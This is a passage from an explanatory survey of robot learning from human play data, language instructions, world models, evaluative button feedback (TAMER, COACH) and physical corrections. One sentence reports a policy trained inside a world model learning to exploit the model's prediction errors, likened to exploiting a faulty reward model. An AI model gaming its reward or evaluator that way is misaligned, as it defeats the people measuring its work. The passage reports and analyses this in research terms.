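If β is too large, the recognition network can reduce the loss most easily by ignoring the route, and the policy then receives a plan that contains no information. Lynch and colleagues found that setting β below 1 was enough to prevent this. Datres and colleagues later proved, under certain assumptions, that the information a plan contains about the operator's actions is at most C/β, where C is a constant. A plan must contain one bit to distinguish two equally common routes without error, so the trained networks can't do this when β is above some value. In the navigation tasks, success fell towards zero as β increased.

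The recognition network is useful only during training, since a robot about to act has no finished window for it to read. At test time, a person supplies the goal state. The proposal network reads the current state and the goal, the program draws one plan from its output, and the policy uses that plan to choose 30 actions per second. The program draws a new plan every 32 steps, or about once a second. Demonstrations of the test tasks lasted about three seconds on average, so the robot would typically need several plans to complete a task.

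### Results in the simulated room

The simulated room contained a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a shelf, a block and three buttons that controlled lights. The 18 tasks included opening and closing the door and the drawer, pressing each button, and lifting, turning or sweeping the block. For comparison, Lynch and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, about 90 minutes of data in total, and trained a separate behaviour-cloning policy for each task. They gave a play policy a task by resetting the scene to the start of a demonstration and supplying the demonstration's final state as the goal.

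They ran one set of tests with the exact positions of all objects and another with camera images. The policies that used exact positions learned from up to three hours of play, and those that used images learned from about seven.

| Policy | Training data | Success with exact positions | Success with camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 separate policies | Demonstrations | 70.3% | 66.5% ± 12.1 |
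| One policy for all tasks | Demonstrations | 66.2% | Not reported |
| Play-GCBC | Play | 77.9% | 58.7% ± 11.6 |
| Play-LMP | Play | 85.5% | 69.4% ± 10.8 |

With exact positions, a single Play-LMP policy clearly did better than the 18 specialists. Sharing one network between tasks does not explain this on its own, since a shared network trained on demonstrations did slightly worse than the specialists.

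Play-LMP's three hours of play were twice as much data as the specialists' 90 minutes of demonstrations, but with only 30 minutes of play it still reached 71.8%, about the same as the specialists. The 90 minutes also presumably exclude the time needed to reset the scene for 1,800 demonstrations.

The results with camera images are much less favourable. Play-LMP and the specialists differed by only 3 percentage points, and Lynch and colleagues report margins of more than 10 points on each figure, so the test doesn't show which is better. Play-LMP also had more than four times as much data as the specialists. Play-GCBC did worse than the specialists, although those margins overlap too. Outside a simulator, a robot usually has to estimate where objects are from its cameras, so the image results are probably a better guide to how useful play is in practice.

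Adding the latent plan improved success by about 8 points with exact positions and 11 with images. The plans were also partly grouped by task, even though training used no task labels. When Lynch and colleagues plotted plans from 512 random windows alongside plans from demonstrations, the plans for drawer tasks fell near one another, as did the plans for button tasks.

How much a latent plan would help on other datasets depends on how many routes the data contain. Datres and colleagues estimated this for five widely used simulated benchmarks and found an average of only 1.0 to 1.2 distinct ways of acting per situation. On these benchmarks, a network that predicted a single sequence of actions remained competitive. They didn't analyse Lynch and colleagues' recording, in which the operator varied their behaviour on purpose. Newer diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing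 noise from random numbers, can represent several routes without a separate plan. But *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that they often concentrate on one way of acting per observation.

Three hours of play for 18 tasks comes to ten minutes of human time per task. That is less than the contractors in the 2017 study needed, but their tasks were very different, and they didn't have to operate a robot. The saving in robot experience is clearer, because the arm needed only the three hours in which a person operated it, whereas learning the backflip took days of simulated practice. However, the amount of play depends on how long people are willing to operate the robot, which *PlayWorld* (2026) gives as a reason to let robots play on their own.

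### Unusual starting positions and second attempts

Lynch and colleagues also moved the gripper away from its usual starting position before each test. They give the results in a shorter workshop version of the paper, *Learning Latent Plans from Play Data* (2019). When they moved the gripper by about 40 cm, the specialists' success rate dropped from 70% to 23%. Play-LMP dropped only from 85% to 79%, and Play-GCBC from 78% to 68%.

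When a policy imitates demonstrations, a small error can put the robot in a situation slightly different from any in the recordings. The policy is more likely to make another error there, so errors can compound. Play covers more situations, so the robot is less likely to reach an unfamiliar one. The demonstrations also started from a narrow range of positions, which made this test particularly hard for the specialists. Demonstrations with more varied starts might have closed part of the gap, but the study didn't include any.

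The play policies sometimes tried again after a failure. In one example, the robot failed twice to close the sliding door and succeeded on the third attempt. In another, it missed an upright block, knocked it over and picked it up. Lynch and colleagues didn't find this behaviour in policies trained only on demonstrations. They suggest it comes from moments in the recording when the operator dropped something and picked it up again, which a researcher would normally cut from a set of demonstrations. The evidence consists of individual examples, so it doesn't show how often retrying led to success.

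Retrying helps if the gripper slipped, but it could injure someone whose hand is keeping the door from closing. A policy trained this way has no separate rule for giving up, so it keeps acting towards the goal until something outside it stops the robot.

### What play doesn't settle

Lynch and colleagues tested the policy in the same simulated room where the operator had played. They expected it to work for goals close to those in the recording, and left open whether a robot trained on play in a living room could work in a kitchen. They also assumed that the operator would divide their time reasonably evenly between the objects. If the operator neglects the drawer, the robot will be bad at opening drawers, and nobody will know this before the robot has to open one unless someone tests it.

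Even in a familiar setting, a policy trained on relabelled goals may fail to combine the movements it has learned. He and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot hand that had to turn a cube to an orientation more than 90 degrees from where it started. Imitation with relabelled goals brought the cube within 34 degrees of the target in 53.9% of trials. They then used the same data, which the robot had mostly collected itself, to train a model that predicts the results of actions. A planner that used this model to pick the best of many possible movements succeeded in 91.4% of trials. The data therefore contained the movements the hand needed, but the imitation policy didn't use them well enough. That policy was closer to Play-GCBC than to Play-LMP, so it's unclear how much a latent plan would have helped.

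A final state also doesn't specify how the robot should reach it. Lynch and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a drawer opened slowly. In the mug task, a picture of the mug on the table, or the sentence that later systems accept instead, wouldn't include the requirement to keep the mug away from the laptop. If the operator sometimes carried the mug over the laptop during play, the policy might do the same. The recognition network could in principle help, because it can turn a complete example into a plan for the policy to follow, but Lynch and colleagues didn't test this.

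Play also contains no information about which goals are worth reaching. A person comparing clips can reject one in which the robot drops the block on the floor. Goal relabelling treats the same drop as a correct example of how to get the block onto the floor, and training gives it the same weight as an equally long clip of the block being put in the drawer.

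## Play on real robots, and how the goal is then stated

A policy trained on play can reach many end states, so someone has to specify which one it should reach. In the 2019 experiments, the researchers gave the policy the final state of a recorded demonstration. A person at home who wants a drawer closed has no such recording, and would have to close the drawer themselves and photograph it to give the robot a goal image.

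### Giving the goal as a sentence

In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) let the user type an instruction instead. Goal relabelling can automatically use the last frame of any window of play as a goal image, but a person has to write the training instruction describing what happened in that window. Lynch and Sermanet therefore labelled only some of the play with instructions and trained one policy on both image and language goals.

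They used the seven hours of simulated play from the 2019 study, which yield about 10 million overlapping windows. For 10,000 of these, untrained annotators watched the clip and answered the question "How do I go from start to finish?" Their answers included "open the drawer" and "slightly close your hand". One network turns a goal image into 32 numbers, another does the same for a sentence, and a single policy accepts either list as its goal. The policy also uses latent plans, as Play-LMP does. Each training step combines a batch of windows with image goals and a batch with sentences:

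loss = ½ · (imitation loss with image goals + imitation loss with sentences)

The policy can use the unlabelled windows to learn how to grip a handle and pull. It then needs the labelled ones mainly to learn which movement a sentence refers to.

| Training data | Goal given as | Success on 18 single tasks | Success on sequences of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 demonstrations with instructions | Text | 20.0% | 7.1% |
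| Play cut to the same length (1.5 hours), with labels | Text | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| Seven hours of play, no labels | Image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| Seven hours of play, 10,000 labels | Text | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| The same, with a pre-trained language model | Text | 74.1% | 61.8% |

All these policies worked from camera images. Stating the goal in a sentence worked about as well as showing a goal image, and training on play worked much better than training on demonstrations, even when there was no more play data than demonstration data. The policy in the last row received each sentence through a language model trained on ordinary text, which helped most with unfamiliar wording. On some 15,000 instructions for the same 18 tasks, worded with synonyms missing from the training labels, it succeeded 60.2% of the time, compared with 37.6% without the language model.

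Lynch and Sermanet's figure of about 0.1% for the labelled share understates the work because it counts overlapping windows. The labelled clips lasted one to two seconds each, so 10,000 random ones would cover roughly a third to a half of the seven-hour recording. If watching a clip and typing a sentence takes 20 seconds, the labels took about 56 hours, eight times as long as the play. However, annotators can work in parallel and don't need a robot or any skill in operating one.

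### Hours of play on a physical arm

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *From Play to Policy*, moved from the simulator to a real robot arm in front of a toy kitchen. Volunteers operated the arm with a virtual-reality controller for about 4.5 hours. The researchers told them which objects they could use but gave them no tasks. Their method, C-BeT, sorts the recorded actions into groups of similar movements. The policy first picks a group and then a small adjustment within it, so it can choose one of two routes instead of averaging them.

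Given a goal image, the policy opened the oven in 9 of 10 attempts and the microwave in 7 of 10, moved the pot to the sink in 5 of 10, and turned a stove knob in 3 of 20. In total, it succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, compared with 13 for a version that couldn't represent several routes.

A policy that ignored the goal and imitated play succeeded 12 times. It opened the oven in 6 of 10 attempts, so part of the success with the oven may reflect what the volunteers often did rather than the goal image. It also turned the knobs more often than C-BeT did, in 5 of 20 attempts. Cui and colleagues traced C-BeT's failure with the knobs to the network that compressed the camera images. Its output did not indicate a knob's position better than chance, and a goal image can specify only what that output preserves.

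The goal images in this test also came from the training recordings. With newly recorded goals, successes fell from 24 to 16. Adding two unfamiliar objects to the scene caused a similar drop, and with four or more the robot completed no tasks.

In *Latent Plans for Task-Agnostic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Rosete-Beas, Mees and colleagues (2022) collected nine hours of play on a similar arm and tested 25 tasks, 20 times each. Their method, TACO-RL, adds a second policy on top of Play-LMP that learns which latent plans to string together, using reinforcement learning on the recorded play alone. A plan gets a reward of 1 if it ends at the goal image and 0 otherwise.

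TACO-RL succeeded in 61% of attempts, compared with 40% for Play-LMP and 11% for reinforcement learning without latent plans. Results ranged from 90% for closing the drawer to 30% for stacking blocks. The nine hours of human play covered 25 tasks, or about 22 minutes per task. That is little human time, but few people would accept a household robot that fails four times in ten.

The study also exposed a weakness of goal images. A photograph taken just after someone opened a drawer shows the gripper at the handle, and a policy can match much of the image by moving the gripper there without pulling. When Rosete-Beas and colleagues used goal images in simulation that showed the arm already moved away, Play-LMP opened the drawer in 12% of attempts, against 87% for TACO-RL. TACO-RL had trained on pairs of images that showed the arm in similar positions but the objects in different ones, with a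 reward of 0 for confusing them. Even so, the goal image has to be consistent with the current scene, so an old photograph of the closed drawer may not work after someone has rearranged the table.

People can also play with their own hands, which is much faster than steering a robot. *MimicPlay* (2023) learned latent plans from such play and used a small number of robot demonstrations to teach the arm to carry them out. It outperformed other imitation methods on 14 long real-world tasks. People spend less time operating the robot this way, but they still have to provide some demonstrations on it.

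### Letting the robot produce the play

The 2020 follow-up *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* used 32 minutes of human play to train a policy without goals, which imitated what a playing person might do next. This policy then generated ten hours of play in the simulator, and a goal-conditioned policy was trained on the human and cloned play together. Average success on the 18 tasks rose from 65.6% to 74.6%. Adding random motion instead of cloned play made the results worse.

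Cloned play is less useful per hour than human play. A human operator reached new arrangements of the objects 10 to 16 times as fast as the clone. In the 2019 study, three hours of human play had produced 85.5% success on the same tasks with a similar policy, so another two and a half hours of human play may well have helped more than ten hours of cloned play. When a smaller network did the cloning, success fell to 54.2%, lower than with no cloned play at all. In some cloned sessions, the robot drifted out of view or hardly moved.

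The clone also needed resets. Every minute, or 600 times in ten hours, the program put the simulated room back into a state from the human recording. A simulator does this instantly, but in a real room someone has to pick the block up off the floor.

A robot can also practise without imitating anyone. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, let the robot set its own goals, as follows:

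1. The robot collects camera images of its surroundings, and a network learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers, z.
2. The program draws a new list at random, z_g, which represents an imagined situation, and makes it the goal.
3. The policy tries to reach the goal. Its reward is higher the closer the current image's list is to the goal's, for example −‖z − z_g‖.
4. The program relabels stored attempts with other goals, so that a failed attempt can still be useful for training.

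After the robot has practised, a user supplies a real goal image, and the program compresses it in the same way. The method needs no operator, labels or hand-written reward, and Nair and colleagues found it efficient enough to train a physical robot from camera images. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) notes that the method treats every imagined situation as reachable at any time. If the images include a red block and a blue one, the robot may spend an attempt trying to produce the red block when only the blue one is on the table. According to *What Can I Do Here?* (2021), the method also learns in a single environment, so a robot would presumably have to practise again in each new kitchen.

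More recent work often uses play to train a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes certain actions. The cube-turning planner of He and colleagues uses one. They trained a policy to imitate minutes of human play, then let it play on the physical hand for about five hours. To reach a requested orientation, the planner draws 1,024 short action sequences from this policy, predicts the result of each with the world model and starts carrying out the best one. It then observes the cube again and replans.

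In provisional results on the physical hand, the planner brought the cube within 34 degrees of the target in 90% of trials, compared with 38% for the cloned policy alone. The world model was rough, with predictions 50 steps ahead off by 28 degrees on average, compared with 39 degrees for assuming that the cube would not move. Frequent replanning presumably made up for much of this error. In simulation, ordinary reinforcement learning needed about 490 times as much robot experience to reach similar success. But planning requires a measure of distance to the goal, and the physical set-up tracked the cube with tags stuck to it.

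*PlayWorld* used large pre-trained models to direct the play. A vision-language model proposed tasks based on what was on the table, such as pushing an object forward. A *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, then controlled the robot as it attempted each task. The system ran for up to eight hours without supervision and collected a total of 30 hours of play, with people only occasionally checking on it or resetting the scene. This play was used to train a world model that generates video of what the cameras would record.

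To test the world model, the researchers ran 18 policies both in the generated video and on the real robot. The predicted and measured success rates had a correlation of 0.88. The researchers also trained policies inside the world model, and report gains of up to 65% in real-world success. The system still requires human effort, because it depends on a model that can already handle objects reasonably well, and training such a model takes a great deal of robot data.

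*Tether* (2026) needed at most ten demonstrations. It matches points on the objects in a demonstration to points in the current scene, then adjusts the recorded movement to fit. Vision-language models pick the next task and judge whether the attempt succeeded. More than 24 hours of play in a household-like setting produced over 1,000 successful trajectories for training other policies.

General-purpose AI models can now attempt the robot's task directly, but they don't yet succeed reliably. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, five human demonstrations of each of four tasks and let them control a robot on their own. Their success rates were low for folding a cloth and closing a lid. The scene was also reset after every attempt. *PlayWorld* and *Tether* largely avoid such resets by having the robot continue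 from wherever it left the objects.

### What the goal leaves out

A picture of the mug on the table doesn't show that the arm must avoid the laptop, or how close it may come to the person on the way. TACO-RL's reward, for instance, would be 1 whether the arm went around the person or brushed against them.

The method even slightly favours shortcuts, because it discounts later rewards. Suppose each additional plan reduces the value of reaching the goal by 10%. A route over the laptop that takes two plans is then worth 0.9, and a detour that takes three is worth 0.81. TACO-RL also penalises actions that don't appear in the recording, so it would be unlikely to take the shortcut if the operator never did, but the reward doesn't penalise a shortcut that the operator took.

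Language could express the missing condition. The labels in Lynch and Sermanet's data include "slowly move the door to the left", which describes how to move the door as well as where. But the researchers told annotators to describe only the main actions, so such details were probably rare. To learn what "keep away from the laptop" means, a policy would presumably need clips that show the difference, with labels that mention it.

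A person can also change a typed instruction during the task. Lynch and Sermanet show someone freeing a stuck arm by typing new instructions. This can help a robot, but it doesn't replace a stop button, because the same policy that got stuck has to carry out the correction.

Practice on real robots carries risks. He and colleagues did not train their reinforcement learning baseline on the physical hand, partly because its unstable early exploration could damage the hardware. Cui and colleagues told their volunteers to put the pot only on the left stove or in the sink, so that nobody would drop it where the robot could not recover it. *PlayWorld* limits how far each joint can move and has the robot bring back any object that drifts towards the edge of its reach. These measures protect the equipment and keep the session going, but they are not designed for a person who reaches across the table.

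He and colleagues wrote no safety rules for their cloned play and relied on the human recordings to show safe handling. Cloned play is probably safer than random motion, but a clone can drift into situations the operator never entered, where it has no careful example to follow. Lynch and Sermanet saw a harmless case of this in simulation, when the arm sometimes flipped into an awkward position that operators had probably avoided and the policy could not get out of it.

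Data collected by a careful operator therefore lacks examples of mistakes. If a mug never tips over in the recordings, a world model may predict that it stays upright however fast it is moved. In *PlayWorld*'s tests, world models trained on human-collected data often predicted success when the real robot had missed its grasp or let the object slip. A policy that practised inside a world model built from demonstrations learned to exploit such errors, and its success on the real robot fell. This is the same problem as a policy exploiting a faulty reward model.

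*PlayWorld* filled this gap by letting the robot fail often, which does little harm when the objects are a toy carrot, blocks and a towel. It would be a poor way to collect data with full cups of coffee beside a person.

Recorded failures are also more useful to a world model than to a policy that imitates them. From a dropped mug, the world model can learn that this way of holding it leads to a fall. But predicting a spill does not prevent one. The planner on the robot hand scores each candidate by its closest predicted approach to the goal:

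score = highest match between goal and prediction at any step

A movement that hits someone and then puts the mug in the right place gets the full score. To change that, an engineer has to add a penalty or a limit to the score, or the robot has to learn one from people.

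## Praise and criticism as a teaching signal: TAMER and COACH

A person who watches a robot carry a mug can object the moment the arm swings over the laptop. *Evaluative feedback* is praise or criticism that a person gives while the robot acts, usually by pressing a positive or negative button. It requires no demonstrations, recorded clips or goal image. But each press is a rough score, and Christiano and colleagues found that people's scores are less consistent than their comparisons. Much of the research on evaluative feedback is about what a button press means.

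### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will say

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The program learns to predict the feedback, Ĥ(s, a), that the trainer will give for action a in situation s. In its simplest form, it corrects the prediction after each press as follows:

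new Ĥ(s, a) = old Ĥ(s, a) + step size × (h − old Ĥ(s, a))

The number h is the feedback the trainer actually gave. The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. If that action is bad, the trainer criticises it until its predicted feedback drops below another action's, and the robot tries that one instead.

Unlike the reward models in earlier sections, TAMER does not add up its predictions over future steps. Knox and Stone argue that a trainer who presses the button has already considered where the action leads. Adding up the presses can even keep a robot from finishing its task. If it earns +1 for every step towards the table and the task ends when it arrives, it can collect more by going back and forth.

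A press always comes slightly late, so the program has to work out which action the person was judging. Knox and Stone spread the credit over recent actions according to how likely each delay is. In one of their tests, the robot acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that people respond after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with all delays in that range equally likely. If a press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

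Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two simulated tasks, and at least a quarter of the trainers for each could not program. Nine people taught it to play Tetris. By the third game, it cleared 66 lines on average, whereas one earlier learning program had needed about 120 games to reach 50. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve its play. Other programs, which searched for good policies over thousands of games, eventually played much better than TAMER, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines.

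In the other task, 19 people each taught an underpowered car to get out of a valley. On average, their cars did better than a standard reinforcement learning program over the first five attempts and about as well after that. Cars taught by the five best trainers stayed ahead throughout, while those taught by the five worst fell somewhat behind. These results exclude practice runs, in which the trainers were still learning.

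### Teaching a physical robot

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) applied TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled robot. The trainer moved an object around the floor and held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. Nexi chose whether to turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still based on the object's distance and angle.

| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Active training | Whole session |
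|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Approach the object and stop in front of it | 27.3 min | 38.5 min |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about 60 cm away | 9.5 min | 11.4 min |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 min | 7.9 min |
| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object is near its front | 4.7 min | 6.9 min |
| Magnetic control | Move as if the object repelled it from behind | 7.3 min | 16.4 min |

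The table covers only the successful sessions. Knox, TAMER's co-inventor, was the only trainer, and he taught the last four behaviours after another half day of practice and with a better strategy. The study therefore shows that feedback alone can teach one robot several behaviours, but not how long another trainer would need.

Nearly all the failed sessions went wrong because the program's information about the situation didn't match what the trainer saw. Most often, the object had moved out of range of the cameras that tracked it, and Nexi was still reacting to the object's last known position. The program then linked the trainer's praise or criticism to the wrong situation. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. Nexi also took a moment to start moving after it had chosen an action, so they made each action last at least 1.5 seconds.

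### Do people judge the action or the improvement?

TAMER works best if the same action in the same situation always gets the same feedback. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the robot improves, but had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested it with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

Online participants had to teach the dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two of three rounds, one group saw it walk straight through the green squares, another saw it take a route that avoided them but was longer than necessary, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third round, all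 the groups saw it take the longer route.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the first step of the last round | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | +9.8 | +24 |
| The same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Better | −10.8 | −18 |

People thus tended to reward a step if it was an improvement and to punish the same step if it wasn't. Fatigue could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback over time, but it can't easily explain why the feedback changes from positive to negative. However, the paper does not report how many people took part, and an experiment with a cartoon dog may not reflect how people treat a robot arm.

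### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed interpreting feedback as an *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the robot's current policy would usually achieve:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the robot takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected total if the policy chooses that first action too. Advantage compares an action with the robot's current policy, whereas the regret formula in an earlier section compared decisions with the best possible ones.

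Suppose a route over the laptop is worth 0 points, a route close to its edge 6 and a wide detour 10. If the robot nearly always goes over the laptop, V is about 0, so the close route has an advantage of +6. Once the robot nearly always takes the wide detour, V is about 10 and the close route has an advantage of −4. The wide detour's advantage has dropped from +10 to about 0, so a teacher who follows the formula stops praising it.

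The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. When the dog repeated its usual route, its advantage was zero, yet people punished it at least as much as the dog that had got worse, whose advantage was negative. Participants may have been comparing the dog's route with the shortest one as well as with its past routes.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already use advantage to adjust a policy, and they normally train a separate network, the critic, to estimate it. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method that MacGlashan and colleagues introduced, uses the person's feedback f instead:

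Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the learning rate, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which θ has to change to make action a more probable. Praise makes the action more probable, criticism makes it less probable, and f = 0 changes nothing. (A later section covers advantage conditioning, which uses the same quantity to train a large pre-trained model.)

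MacGlashan and colleagues showed that this rule leads to a policy that no small change can improve, provided the feedback equals the advantage on average. A person can only guess the advantage from watching the robot. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021). They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges with advantage feedback and two other kinds of feedback.

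### When the teacher falls silent

Suppose a teacher has trained the mug robot to go around the laptop, usually by pressing the button four times in quick succession, which counts as +4. TAMER now predicts 4 for the detour and 2 for the straight route, which earned praise when there was no laptop. A COACH policy takes the detour 90% of the time. Satisfied, the teacher says nothing on the next trip, then gives a single press on each of the two after that. The robot takes the detour on all three trips. With a step size of 0.5 for TAMER and a learning rate of 1 for COACH, the numbers change as follows:

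| Teacher's feedback | TAMER's prediction for the detour | COACH's probability of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three trips | 4 | 90% |
| Silence | 4 | 90% |
| One press (+1) | 2.5 | 92% |
| One press (+1) | 1.75 | 93% |

Silence alone does no harm with either method. Knox and Stone skip the update when there is no feedback, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention. If TAMER recorded silence as a score of 0, its prediction would fall to 2 after one silent trip and to 1 after two.

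The methods differ in how they handle faint praise. Because TAMER predicted more than +1, a +1 lowers the rating it predicts for that action, and after two such presses the robot will take the straight route over the laptop. In COACH, any praise strengthens the action it follows.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same effect on a physical robot. With TAMER, they taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid presses, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. When the trainer praised it once for this, it moved forward.

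### Testing the methods against each other

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the methods in a small grid world with a synthetic teacher. They added Q-learning to the comparison, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that treats feedback as reward to accumulate.

| What the teacher's feedback expressed | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for reaching the goal or entering a bad square | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Learned only when feedback also affected earlier actions |
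| Praise for every correct action | Performed poorly, because it avoided finishing | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Advantage over the current policy | Still poor after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | Never improved in 29% of runs | Learned best |

Each method did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, so the comparison can't show which method suits people best. The test also used a simplified TAMER. As printed, its update rule adds the value of each press to the prediction instead of moving the prediction towards that value, so faint praise could not have caused its failures.

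The physical trials used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose one of five actions about 30 times a second. The trainer gave +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH applied each signal to the action taken 0.2 seconds earlier and, through an *eligibility trace*, to the actions before it. The trace is a running record of recent actions in which older ones gradually lose weight. An action lost half its weight in about half a second for +1 and −1, but in almost four minutes for +4, so a single +4 could reward a long sequence of actions.

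The trainer used the +4 button for a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow a pink ball, then using the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and finally rewarding the whole sequence. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

COACH learned this and four other behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several steps. It also tended to lose earlier behaviours as it learned new ones, so the trainer had to repeat the feedback.

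Two minutes is very little human time, and the robot needs no further experience because it learns while the person watches. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the strategies COACH was built for. The researchers had also designed the image features by hand around the colours of the ball and the cylinder. Someone outside the research team teaching a robot to handle unfamiliar objects would have neither advantage.

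### How people actually teach

In an MIT thesis, Thomaz (2006) found that people want to guide what the robot tries next, quickly form an idea of how it learns, and use praise and criticism in different ways. People press the reward button to encourage actions the robot has not taken yet, as well as to judge what it has just done. If someone presses it while the gripper hovers beside the mug, hoping that it will close, both TAMER and COACH credit the hovering. A separate button for encouragement reduces this misuse.

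Trainers also differ in how they give feedback. According to Zhang and colleagues, some reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, others mainly punish, and some hardly respond at all. Experience with training pets can affect a trainer's style. In one experiment, trainers changed what they meant by silence depending on whether researchers had told them the learner would take it as approval or disapproval. A program that learns from silence therefore has to interpret it the way the trainer was told it would.

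The right delay depends on the setting. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds for the TurtleBot, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which describes a later version of COACH, used a delay of just over one second.

Deep TAMER, from 2018, used neural networks to learn an Atari bowling game from screen images. Zhang and colleagues report that it eventually played better than the people who trained it. This is an old result from a single game, but it supports the earlier comparison of a human teacher to a sports coach.

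### Criticism comes after the fact

Evaluative feedback lets a person respond to dangerous behaviour sooner than comparing clips afterwards does, but not soon enough to prevent it. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond. Nexi moved at 7.5 centimetres per second, so it covered at most 6 centimetres in that time, but an arm moving at half a metre per second would cover up to 40 centimetres. Pressing the negative button also only changes what the robot learns, so the trainer had a separate button that turned off learning and made Nexi stand still.

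Knox and colleagues had begun preliminary work on having the robot signal its intended action, so that a trainer could criticise a harmful action before it happens. This would require the robot to wait for an answer and the person to understand the signal. Criticism also doesn't tell the robot what to do instead. If the arm moves over the laptop, pressing the negative button once makes that movement less likely, but the robot may have to try several others before it finds the way around.

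## Pushing the arm: learning from physical corrections

Criticism only signals that something is wrong, but a push on the arm also shows which way the arm should move. Most robots that work near people don't use this information. They run *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), written by researchers who developed an alternative, explains that such an arm gives way when someone pushes it and returns to its old path when they let go. If that path leads over the laptop, the person has to keep holding the arm away from it.

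In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and their co-workers proposed instead that a push is evidence that the robot's objective is wrong, because the person would usually have no reason to intervene if it were right. The robot should therefore use the push to improve the rest of the current task. Losey and colleagues developed this idea further in 2021.

### From a push to a new plan

The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the mug task, and the robot has to find the weights. Ideally it would keep a probability for every possible set of weights and compute the best response to all of them, but this takes far too long for an arm that has to react while someone is pushing it. Losey and colleagues therefore keep only the most probable weights and repeat four steps throughout the task:

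1. The robot follows its planned path under impedance control and measures any force the person applies.
2. It bends the planned path in the direction of the force, to estimate the path the person wants.
3. It compares the features of the two paths and adjusts the weights.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

The path bends smoothly, as described in the first section. Suppose the planned path has five points, all 50 cm above the table, and someone presses the middle one down by 10 cm. The bent path has heights of 50, 45, 40, 45 and 50 cm. Moving only the middle point would put a sudden dip in the path, which nobody is likely to want.

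The robot then changes its weights as follows:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

The constant α sets how much the robot learns from each push. Suppose α is 0.5, and pressing the arm down raises the "low" feature by 0.4. The person's hand also twists the gripper a little, which raises a "tilt" feature by 0.1. The weight on "low" rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the weight on "tilt" by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

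This rule follows from the noisy-choice model if we also assume that people avoid large corrections. The robot chooses weights to maximise the bent path's reward minus the planned path's, with a penalty for moving far from its starting weights. If the weight on "low" starts at 0 and α = 0.5, the robot maximises 0.4w − w²/(2α), which is highest at w = 0.2.

Because the robot learns weights and not just a new path, one push can affect parts of the task the person hasn't touched. In an example from Losey and colleagues, someone pushes a robot away from one obstacle, and the new plan also keeps a greater distance from a second obstacle further along. In simulation, they compared this robot with one that only adopts the bent path. In a task where a cup had to stay clear of a laptop, the robot that learned weights followed the desired path on its own after four corrections, while the other needed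 more because each correction changed only part of the path.

Losey and colleagues also tested how much the shortcuts worsen performance by comparing the fast method with a more complete solution, computed offline, that kept probabilities for the possible weights. In a flat simulated world, a point-shaped robot had to carry coffee closer to the table. They measured *regret*, here the reward the robot lost compared with the ideal path. When the simulated person's corrections followed the model's assumptions, normalised regret was 0.55 for the offline solution and 0.62 for the fast method. They call the difference negligible next to the gap between either method and plain impedance control. But the test had only one unknown weight, and the offline solution considered just two values for it. With many weights, the offline solution requires too much computation, so nobody knows how large the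 difference would be.

### Learning one feature at a time

In the example with the gripper, the person didn't mean to tilt the mug. If the same twist accompanied four pushes, the weight on "tilt" would rise by 0.2, as much as a single push changed the weight on height. The person would then have to push the mug upright again to undo that change.

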